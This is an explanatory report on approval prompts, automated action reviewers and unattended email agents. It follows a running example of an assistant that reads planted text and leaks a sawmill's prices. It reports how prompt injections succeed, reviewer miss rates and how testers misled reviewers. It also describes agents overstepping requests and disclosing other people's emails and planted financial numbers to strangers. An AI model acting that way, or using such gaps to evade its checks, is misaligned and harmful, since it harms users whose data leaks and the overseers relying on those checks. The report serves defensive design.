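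Anthropic reports that 62% of users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, frequent prompts lead people to approve everything blindly or switch the prompts off. This isn't inevitable, since people heeded most browser warnings about malicious software, which were almost always right.

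The obvious response is to ask less often, but someone must then decide when to ask. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this decision as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel. The participants usually checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went back to the beginning to find the first mistake. They then explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the work from that point.

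Their model looks for the checkpoints that minimise the total time this takes. Suppose the user last checked step *i* and will next check step *j*. If every step takes equally long to inspect or redo, the expected cost of that stretch is

*c* + Σ *P*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *g* + *e* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *w*]

Here *c* is the time needed to check the result, and *P*(*m*) is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*. The user takes time *g* to inspect each step when looking for the mistake and *e* to explain the correction, and the agent takes *w* to redo each step. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints that takes the least time.

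One of the tasks was an online shopping trip with eight steps, each taking the agent 20 seconds. If the first step goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent spends 160 seconds redoing the work. A check after the fourth step would cut that to 80 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and simulated agents. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks and 265 with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks. Most of the time saved was on tasks where the mistake came early. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task slightly slower.

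The experiment measured time and had no attacker, so it doesn't show that better-timed checks catch more leaks. In the model, anyone who checks a wrong result also recognises that it is wrong, so *r* is effectively 1. The model also counts only lost time, so an email that gives away the sawmill's prices is no worse than any other step that needs redoing, and an assistant that seldom made mistakes would hardly ever have to ask for confirmation.

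Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit, giving an email to the wrong recipient as an example of harm that time doesn't capture. They suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. They argue that because human oversight takes effort, it should go where it matters most. This is also the best reply to Willison, because an assistant that asks only about consequential emails shows prompts rarely enough for people to read them.

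Showing fewer confirmation dialogs can stop more leaks if they appear for the right emails. Suppose one draft in 1,000 would leak private data and every dialog shows the full email, so *d* is 1. All the values below are invented.

| When the assistant asks | *a* | *r* | Leaks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every email | 1 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Before the 5% that look most consequential | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32% |
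| The same, but the attacker makes the leak look routine | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4% |

In the second row, the manager sees about 50 dialogs instead of 1,000. The share of dialogs that contain a leak rises from 0.1% to about 1.6%, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. With these values, selective asking is better if the software picks out more than 37.5% of the leaking drafts.

Willison anticipated the problem in the last row. He considered having software learn which actions are low-risk and approve them automatically, but said this made him "very nervous" because attackers look for the cases such a system misjudges. A reply to a known supplier about delivery dates would probably look routine to such a system.

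Participants in Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day, over a third of them for risky apps. By the end, those who saw warnings with a fixed design still approved nearly half of the risky apps, and those who saw warnings with a changing design approved about a quarter. A purchasing manager can easily send five consequential emails in a morning, so an assistant that asked for approval of each one could show more dialogs than the participants saw in a day.

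## Do standing rules or an automated reviewer block more than a user who is asked each time?

An assistant that asks less often needs a way to tell which actions require approval. Users can set standing rules in advance, or an automated reviewer (a model or program) can check actions in the user's place as they come up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both approaches with asking the user about everything, and standing rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Other tests suggest that an automated reviewer can block far more than a typical user does, but nearly all of these tests involve programming.

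### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan's 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of inbox, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the user's request. The other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond it. The assistant overstepped without any attacker's involvement. Every request for approval described the action in plain words, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

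Participants in one group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

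| | Asked each time | Model review | User's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than asking each time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from asking each time remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the time saved could be due to chance.

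The groups that blocked more still let through most of the requested actions. Participants allowed 94.1% of these actions when asked each time and 96.9% with model review. The share was also high with standing rules, but at most 97.1%, because "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 requested actions.

Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone. The original sample gave a similar result, with rules blocking 25.0 points less than asking each time. But only 16 people in that sample had rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each group, one this small would rarely occur by chance. Some people may have quit when they had to set rules, and those who stayed may have been more permissive.

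The 53.9% for model review measures people's refusals, because the model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 requested ones. If it had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also the airport ride and two deletions that the user wanted. This result is promising, but it is based on a single set of 18 decisions.

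The comparison also tests the idea that people pay more attention when an assistant asks less often. With model review, participants saw ten requests instead of 18, and seven of the ten were unwanted. They still refused no more of the unwanted requests than the people who saw all 18. But a day of 18 requests may be too short for attention to fade, so any benefit of fewer prompts could appear only after weeks of use.

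### Why did the rules block so little?

Participants mostly used their rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for all four categories.

As a result, participants still received prompts for 199 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved most of the 148 unrequested actions that the assistant carried out.

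Participants with standing rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for participants asked each time and 46.1% for those with an automated reviewer. Part of the gap arises because the rules affected who saw each prompt. Someone who had banned access to private information was never asked whether the assistant could read their messages, so more permissive people answered that request. This can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead under rules even when automatic decisions are counted.

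Yan's data can't show why people with rules were more lenient. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. They felt no less in control than the other groups, even though their assistant did more things they hadn't requested.

Many participants also approved things they had earlier said the assistant should never do. Before the simulated day, everyone had answered questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should post a public update without being asked. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had answered "never" but then chose an "ask" rule for the category. They approved the action in 24 of those cases when the prompt appeared.

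"Ask" is still a reasonable choice for anyone who can't foresee what a rule will cover. A ban on deletion would have kept the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary, while blanket permission would have let it delete an old work timesheet. Yan suggests narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient or the amount. But broad categories don't explain every choice of "ask". Both actions involving private information were unrequested, so banning them wouldn't have blocked anything users wanted done. Only ten of the 35 participants banned them, while 23 chose "ask", and most of those 23 then let the assistant read their bank transactions and private messages.

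Programmers tend to err in the opposite direction, by allowing too much. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI similarly allowed every command beginning with the word "python". These programmers had probably tired of repeated prompts, whereas Yan's participants set their rules before seeing any.

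### What happened to the messages?

Two of the seven unrequested actions involved communicating with other people, and the table shows how often each went ahead. The figures for rules include two people whose rules let the assistant send automatically. That count of two was reconstructed from Yan's other counts.

| Unrequested action | Asked each time | Model review | User's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
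| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 33 of 35 (94%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |

Most people apparently didn't mind the call, so letting it through may not have been a failure. Excluding it raises the blocking rates to 68% for asking each time, 60% for model review and 45% for rules, but the gap stays as wide. The public post is more like a leak, because it tells strangers that the user is away from home. People with rules let the post through more than twice as often as people who were asked each time.

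The user also asked the assistant to send three messages: a reply to a dinner host, a note to a roommate and a meeting invitation to a colleague. The model allowed all three without a prompt. Of the 35 participants with rules, 31 had chosen "ask" for sending, so they saw a prompt for each message. By the same reconstruction, two others had chosen "never", which blocked all three.

The purchasing manager's reply to the timber supplier belongs with those three messages because she asked for it. Yan tested whole actions that nobody had requested, while the manager's leak is one sentence in an email she wants to send. A reviewer that checks only whether she requested the email would let that sentence through. A rule about sending wouldn't separate the delivery dates from the sawmill's prices either. "Allow" would send both, "never" would leave the supplier without an answer, and "ask" would bring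 back the confirmation dialog.

Standing rules in a real product could also fail because the software misjudges which rule applies. Yan sorted the tools into categories by hand for the experiment, but separately built a program that uses a language model to sort them by their descriptions. In a simulation on 120 tools, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the misses to 11% but added unnecessary prompts. A document tool that can also share files is harder to sort than one called send_email.

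### How often do automated reviewers miss something?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the reviewers in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tests Anthropic's reviewer independently, using deliberately ambiguous requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results of that test.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions missed | Described by |
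|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests | 81.0% | BestHub |
| Codex, synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
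| Codex, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

Automated reviewers have low false-alarm rates in ordinary use. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of sampled requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace.

Anthropic keeps its false-alarm rate low by using a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower check that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The first check alone missed 6.6% of real oversteps and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second raised misses to 17% but cut false alarms about twentyfold, to 0.4%.

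The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic still calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions and many of the other actions are synthetic.

The 81.0% comes from a much harder test, in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open how far the agent could go. It also counts file edits that the reviewer never checks. Of the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. BestHub points out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the two tests used different material. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, so the current version might do better.

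The manager's request is similarly ambiguous, because she asked for a reply about delivery dates without saying what else it could contain. So the harder test may be a better guide to her case than the favourable ones, even though its tasks were about programming.

### Does the model beat the person?

The most direct comparison comes from dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. The professional testers refused 13.6% of them, while the automated reviewer blocked 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and would have allowed only six that the testers refused. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

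The automated reviewer's blocking rate also stayed flat through long sessions, while the testers' rate fell. This is the clearest argument for using a model as the reviewer, and it applies to email as much as to programming, because a model processes each draft in full no matter how many it has already checked.

Anthropic also reports evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

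Whether an automated reviewer blocks more than a person depends on how careful the person is. According to Anthropic, the reviewer's 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who had switched off the prompts, but arguably worse for someone who checks every action carefully. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% when asked each time. They did far better than the professional testers, perhaps because they were judging familiar actions described in plain words.

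Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises people to stay close and review Claude's work, or to consider approving actions manually, when money, important files or "messages sent as you" are at stake. For messages, this advice helps only if people read them.

### How much protection does a reviewer add against hijacking?

These prompt injection tests show little about how much the automated reviewer blocks, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded with the reviewer on, compared with an average of 0.09% without it.

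A reviewer's effect is clearer in OpenAI's results from the same test. Without a reviewer, about 137 of 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded (19.03%), compared with about 42 of 720 with one (5.83%). The reviewer therefore stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Seven in ten is far below the 99.3% that Trębacz and colleagues report for synthetic injections. One reason may be that their reviewer checks only actions that cross the boundary of the agent's workspace, so it would miss any attack that stayed inside. Their figure falls to 90.2% when they include attacks that delete or alter data, although they consider many of the extra misses too minor to block. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser tools.

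Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they say nobody should treat the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Like the assistant it supervises, a reviewer can be influenced by the language it reads.

Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting what its reviewer reads. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the assistant's explanations. In the supplier case, a planted paragraph couldn't influence the reviewer directly, because it would arrive as the result of a mail search. The assistant also couldn't argue to the reviewer that the manager had implicitly agreed to share the prices. A separate check scans incoming content and warns the assistant about suspected injections.

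Under this restriction, the reviewer would see that the assistant had opened a file and that the draft quoted a price, but it couldn't read the file to check whether the price came from there. Anthropic accepts this because the restriction makes the reviewer harder to manipulate with planted text. In the company's tests, a reviewer that read the full record was also worse at catching oversteps. Removing the user's messages too would have reduced misses further, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

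Suspicious wording can also cause a false alarm. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email that imitated a typical injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. A manager who wanted to forward the supplier's planted paragraph to her security team could be blocked in the same way.

### What does the reviewer misunderstand?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one case, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic hasn't found a way to reword the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

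A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the manager's email. She asked for a reply to this supplier, and she may have let the assistant quote prices to it before. The reviewer could detect the confidential figure and still treat her request as permission to send it.

Anthropic has since given its reviewer explicit rules about secrets, confidential information and where each may go. The reviewer is also now designed never to approve sending data or secrets to outside destinations. These rules are easier to apply to code, which usually belongs in one known place, than to the manager's job, which consists of sending information to other companies. For that job, the reviewer has to work out which parts of the information are confidential.

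If the published rates applied to email, an automated reviewer would do much better than volunteers have done with any dialog. Suppose one draft in 1,000 leaks. A reviewer with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would hold up about four harmless emails per 1,000 drafts and stop the leak 83% to 94% of the time. But Anthropic tested synthetic leaks such as uploads to outside servers and passwords hidden in web addresses. Neither company has published a miss rate for a polite, requested email that contains one confidential sentence.

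### Can software learn what the user would allow?

An automated reviewer applies a general idea of what is risky, but people differ in what they are willing to share. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in invented situations about topics such as health, finance and entertainment. They then used a system to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people.

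The predictor was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when limited to its most confident predictions. With no history for a user, accuracy was 66.9%. Including the user's decisions on just one to four earlier requests improved accuracy by 10.8%.

Wu and colleagues found that people's preferences were fairly consistent within a given context, but Guo and colleagues found that the same person's judgements of messages matched across scenarios only 64% of the time. Both findings could hold if people have stable views about specific kinds of sharing, such as sending their medical records to a clinic, but not about privacy in general. A system could then learn the manager's habits with haulage invoices and still predict badly when a reply included a rival's contract.

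The system learns what people would allow, so it can predict their choices accurately and still make bad decisions. Wu and colleagues found that participants often gave assistants too much permission or too little. If Yan's participants had trained such a system with their approvals, it would have learned to let the assistant read private messages that many of them had earlier wanted to protect.

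### Reusing an approval within limits

Software can reuse a decision the user has already made instead of predicting one. Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the assistant could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still asks about new recipients. This would remove many pointless prompts, but it would be the wrong rule for the manager. She has probably approved dozens of emails to the timber supplier, so the one containing the sawmill's prices would go out without a dialog.

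Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a system called ConLeash that limits each approval more tightly. It summarises a tool call as a boundary with four parts:

φ = (where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, what the action does)

If the user has already allowed a boundary φ′, ConLeash lets a new call through only when the call's boundary φ lies within φ′ in all four respects. Suppose the manager lets the assistant send files from her delivery folder to the timber supplier. The assistant can then send the supplier next month's schedule from that folder without a prompt. ConLeash asks again if the assistant tries to send a file from the contracts folder, or to send the schedule to someone else.

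Users can also set limits that later approvals can't override, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to external recipients. ConLeash enforces these limits even if the assistant compresses a file before attaching it. The sawmill's price is harder to track because the assistant would have read it in a contract and retyped it in a sentence.

On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded an earlier approval. In 50 sessions with real agents, it caught 278 of 291 calls that exceeded an approval (95.5%). The first result comes from a test that Li and colleagues built, so the second is probably the better guide.

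They also had 16 people use both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. With ConLeash, participants granted limited, lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "always allow" for a whole tool with the ordinary prompts. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and all 16 trusted it more than letting a model decide. This suggests that people will set lasting rules if the software offers narrow ones when they are needed. Yan's participants, who had to choose among four broad categories in advance, mostly didn't set lasting rules.

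But when ConLeash catches a call that breaks no absolute limit, it only asks the user again. The 95.5% is therefore closer to *a*, the chance that a dialog appears, than to the share of leaks stopped. If users approved two-thirds of these requests, as Yan's participants did under their own rules, ConLeash would stop about 32% of the unwanted actions that exceeded an earlier approval.

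## What replaces approval when an agent runs with nobody present?

A system like ConLeash can choose a good moment to ask for approval, but someone still has to answer, and nobody is watching an unattended agent. Suppose the purchasing manager has set one up to answer suppliers' questions about delivery dates. If the timber supplier writes at 2 a.m., the agent could send it the sawmill's prices before the manager wakes up.

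### How an email starts a run

The manager makes all her decisions before the supplier's email exists.

1. She connects her mail account, writes instructions for the agent and chooses a trigger, such as any new message from a supplier.
2. She decides what the agent may do without asking, or leaves the default settings in place.
3. The supplier's email arrives. The agent's software starts a run and gives the model her instructions and the email.
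4. The model reads the planted paragraph, opens the sawmill contract and writes a reply that quotes it.
5. The model calls send_email. The software checks the permissions she stored in step 2. If they require her approval, nobody is at the screen to give it.

According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a new Gmail message, a Slack message or activity on a code repository can start a task. Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a training course for office workers as well as developers, teaches how to build a trigger that fires when email reaches an Outlook inbox. Microsoft also gives the example of a meeting assistant that sends the agenda and books resources whenever someone creates a calendar event.

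The owner of a scheduled agent chooses when it runs, but outsiders may still have written what it reads. For example, Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* suggests a daily briefing that summarises the past day's emails. A message trigger lets an outsider choose both the time and much of the content. An attacker can send a message on a Saturday night, see what comes back and try again with different wording. OpenAI lets event-triggered tasks run up to 30 times an hour, so the 15 attempts that made attacks more successful in Gray Swan's benchmark could fit into half an hour.

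The owner can limit who starts a run. ChatGPT's Gmail tasks can filter messages by sender or subject, which would block messages from strangers but not from the timber supplier.

The stored permissions are often broader than the job requires. A scheduled task in Claude Code includes all of its creator's connected services by default, and Claude can make changes through them as well as read from them. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, event triggers always run with the credentials of the agent's builder. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* warns that other users of the agent may be able to reach data or perform actions with those credentials.

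Under Anthropic's rule for Claude Code scheduled tasks, the saved instructions tell Claude what to do, but they can't count as approval for an action during the run because nobody is giving them live. By that rule, an instruction to "answer suppliers' questions" wouldn't approve any particular reply, but the manager's stored permissions could still let the reply through.

### Agents that answered strangers

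For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran several OpenClaw agents for two weeks with no required approval step. Each agent had its own email account and access to the chat service Discord, and 20 AI researchers tried to break them. The agents answered routine emails and referred unusual or suspicious ones to their owners. But the team had put no restrictions on the agents' tools, so an owner saw a message before it was sent only if the agent submitted it for approval.

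One researcher, who didn't own the agent Ash, asked it for help with missing emails and said time was short. Ash gave the researcher a file listing the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. When the researcher asked for the text as well, Ash supplied the contents of nine unrelated emails.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted an invented social security number and bank account number. Jarvis refused a non-owner's direct request for the social security number, but then disclosed both numbers when the same person asked for the contents of the emails. A third agent, Doug, revealed its owner's private email address while refusing a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with the owner.

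Jarvis's two answers show why it's risky to let the model decide when to consult its owner. The direct request named something obviously sensitive, which gave the model a reason to stop, but the broader request looked like ordinary help with email. Shapira and colleagues place these agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. Level 2 agents can carry out defined tasks, whereas level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person.

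Ash and Jarvis also made their disclosures through chat, so a dialog on send_email would not have appeared. If an agent talks to outsiders, each of its answers is an outgoing message and needs the same protection as an email.

The study doesn't show how often such leaks happen, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for proof that serious failures were possible. The agents also had unusually broad access, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get help forging email. The agents' own scheduled jobs often failed to start, so they acted mostly in response to people's messages, like the manager's agent, which runs when a supplier writes.

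OpenClaw's developers have fixed a related weakness in its mail triggers. OpenClaw had been passing the text of incoming emails to the agent as a trusted prompt, so a stranger's instructions had the same standing as the owner's. The fix marks the text as external content and looks for suspicious patterns. The developers described a possible attack, not an actual leak. The change probably wouldn't have protected Ash's emails, because the researcher asked for them openly, without disguising the request as the owner's.

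### What do products do when nobody can approve?

An application that reaches a send with nobody present has five main options.

| At the send | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Send anyway | Nothing, unless another check blocks the email | A leak goes out at once, and the owner may never see it |
| Save a draft | Any email from leaving before the owner sends it | The owner has to finish every reply |
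| Hold for approval | Any email from leaving before the owner decides | Replies are late, and the whole task may stop |
| Refuse after a time limit | Leaks that the owner doesn't get to in time | Harmless replies fail too |
| Send after a delay in which the owner can cancel | Leaks that the owner spots in time | Every reply is late, and leaks the owner misses still go out |

Copilot Studio's triggers are closest to the first option. Once a builder publishes an agent with a trigger, the agent reacts every time the trigger fires. Microsoft tells builders who want an agent to run by itself to set up each action with their own credentials, so that it never has to ask a user to log in. This advice is about logins, not content approval, but Microsoft's overview also doesn't describe any step where a person checks an outgoing message.

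Most of Microsoft's safeguards are set up before the agent runs. The agent can use only the actions its builder has given it, the builder can narrow the conditions that trigger it, and the organisation's administrators can block triggers altogether. An activity page records what the agent did, which could help the manager investigate a leak but not prevent it.

Claude can also send without asking if its user has allowed this in advance. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a tool set to "Always allow" runs in Auto mode without a dialog and, unless the tool is marked as destructive, without the automated check. Someone who chose that setting to avoid interruptions at her desk may not realise that she has also removed the check when she is away. Users can limit the permission to one scheduled task by choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks. But they make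 that choice after seeing one email, and it covers every future email the task sends.

Sending a message from ChatGPT may require approval, in which case OpenAI says the task pauses until the user reviews it. OpenAI also advises people whose event-triggered task has stopped responding to look for a pending approval, so one unanswered request can apparently delay replies to later emails. If an odd message triggers a request on Friday evening and nobody reviews it until Monday, every supplier could go without an answer over the weekend.

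If the manager sets Claude's email tool to "Always ask", a scheduled task may wait for her approval or finish without using the tool. The email stays unsent either way, but if the task finishes, she might assume that the supplier had received an answer. Claude Code's run history could mislead her in the same way, because it marks a run as successful if the session ended normally, even if Claude couldn't complete the work. She would have to open the transcript to check whether it did.

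Anthropic has made Claude Code's scheduled tasks more likely to wait for a person's approval. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation said there were no approval prompts during a run. Now a classifier allows or blocks most actions that would otherwise need approval, but some wait for a person. A run also waits if the classifier keeps blocking what Claude tries to do.

Holding actions for approval can annoy people enough that they give it up. In *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding agent complains of waking up to find it waiting for approval to use its tools. The user looked for a way to approve many tools at once but couldn't find one. Blanket approval would have let the task finish, but nobody would have reviewed what the agent did.

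An agent that saves a draft can finish its work instead of waiting for approval. In a programming example from Anthropic, a monitoring alert starts a task and Claude drafts a code change for the engineer on duty to review. For email, an employer could allow the tool that creates drafts and block the one that sends them. Claude denies a blocked tool in every mode, so planted text can't override the restriction. The manager loses some of the benefit of automation because she has to send each reply herself.

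OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends giving the agent even less power. A separate agent reads each incoming email in its own sandbox, with no access to files, the web or commands, and writes a summary. By default, it doesn't send the summary anywhere. This agent couldn't leak the sawmill contract, because it couldn't open the file. It couldn't look up delivery dates either, so the manager would have to pass the question to a more capable assistant, and the summary might still contain the planted paragraph.

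OpenClaw can also refuse an action if nobody approves it in time. OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* explains how a plugin, such as one that sends email, can pause an action and ask for approval. The request expires after two minutes by default and ten at most. If nobody answers or no approval screen is available, OpenClaw blocks the action, and clicking the expired request doesn't unblock it.

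OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* says that a run waits for a decision when a command needs approval, and that answering "Always allow" creates a standing permission for later runs. By default, the scheduler stops an unattended agent run after 60 minutes, so a run that starts at 2 a.m. may be stopped before anyone approves the command at breakfast.

OpenClaw's plugin prompt also has little room for an email. Its description can hold 512 characters, or about 90 words, and it can list up to five recipients along with the total number. OpenClaw tells developers to leave private data out of the prompt, because it may appear in a chat where other people can read it. A developer who follows this sensible advice would leave out the sawmill's price, so the manager could answer within two minutes and still not see the leak.

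The last option is a delay during which the owner can cancel. Many email programs give people a few seconds to undo a send, but an unattended agent would need a delay long enough for the owner to notice a notification, open the email and read it.

### What happens if the owner doesn't answer?

A time limit and a cancellation window can use the same screen and the same deadline, but they treat silence in opposite ways. Let *q* be the chance that the owner answers before the deadline. As before, *d* is the chance that the screen shows the leak and the approval binds, and *r* is the chance that the owner then refuses. If silence means refusal,

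P(leak stopped) = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *d* × *r*

If silence means consent,

P(leak stopped) = *q* × *d* × *r*

Suppose the manager answers one request in five before the deadline, *d* is 0.8, *r* is 0.5, and she approves 90% of the harmless replies she checks. All these values are invented.

| If she doesn't answer | Leaks stopped | Harmless replies sent |
|---|---|---|
| The application refuses | 88% | 18% |
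| The application sends | 8% | 98% |
| The application keeps waiting until she answers | 40% | 90%, many of them late |

Most of the 88% comes from emails the manager never looked at, so it doesn't mean that she is good at spotting leaks. The rule that blocks those emails also blocks most of the harmless ones. An application could make this less of a problem by saving each refused email as a draft.

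The outsider's control over timing matters most for the cancellation window, because an attacker who knows when the manager sleeps can choose that time. At 2 a.m., *q* is close to zero, so a one-hour window gives her almost no protection, while a time limit that ends in refusal stops nearly everything. The application could count only her working hours towards the delay, but a supplier who wrote on Friday night would then wait until Monday, just as if the application had held the email.

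### Forty drafts in the morning

If the application holds the emails or saves them as drafts, the manager may start her day with a queue of them. Reviewing 40 emails would take her about 11 minutes at 16 seconds each, the median time that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with a short description. It would take 22 minutes at 33 seconds each, the median with their consequence screen.

Neither gives her time to read much. The table assumes each draft and incoming email is 150 words long and that she reads at the average speed of 238 words a minute.

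| How she reviews 40 drafts | Total time |
|---|---|
| 16 seconds for each | 11 min |
| 33 seconds for each | 22 min |
| Reading every draft in full | 25 min |
| Reading every draft and the email it answers | 50 min |

She also has less context than she would at her desk, where she has usually just read the supplier's question before asking for a reply and knows what the answer should contain. She didn't request any of these 40 replies individually and may not know what the supplier asked, so a draft that compares the supplier's price with a competitor's could look like a reasonable answer.

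A list of pending approvals may not give the reviewer enough context. A Cloudflare programming guide has sample code for such a list, in which each entry shows a short description, an amount, the requester's name and the time. Those details might be enough to recognise a payment, but not to decide whether a supplier should see a particular sentence in an email. An email queue would need to show the draft beside the incoming message and any files the assistant had opened.

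Most queues will contain nothing harmful. If one draft in 1,000 leaks private data, as in the earlier invented example, a manager who reviews 40 drafts a day would get a leaking one about once every 25 working days. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the planted commands that came after 50 or more prompts, and the manager would review close to that many drafts in one sitting. An attacker could also send several dull questions first to place the leaking draft among a dozen similar ones.

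Hossain and colleagues ran short sessions, so their results don't show how many leaks people would catch in a long queue of mostly harmless drafts. Researchers could test this by giving people the same drafts either one at a time, as each request came up, or all together the next morning.

Reviewing drafts together could also help the manager, who can choose a quiet time instead of answering dialogs in the middle of other work, and can compare the drafts. If the software recorded which files each draft came from, it could group the 39 that used only the delivery schedule and list the one that used the sawmill contract separately. She would notice that draft more easily there than among a day's dialogs. A button that approved all 40 at once would remove this advantage, and because using it would do no harm on most mornings, she would have little reason to stop.

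A held draft can also become wrong while it waits, for instance if the supplier sends a correction at 7 a.m. Before releasing the email, the application should therefore check the recipients again and show her any newer messages in the thread.

Requiring a person to approve an email can remove another safeguard. When the manager sets Claude's email tool to "Always ask", her answer replaces Auto mode's automated check for that tool. In Anthropic's test of planted commands, the automated check did far better than people. If the results for email were similar, a manager who clicked through 40 drafts in a hurry would stop fewer leaks than the automated check. An application could keep both safeguards by running the automated check first and asking her only about the drafts that passed.
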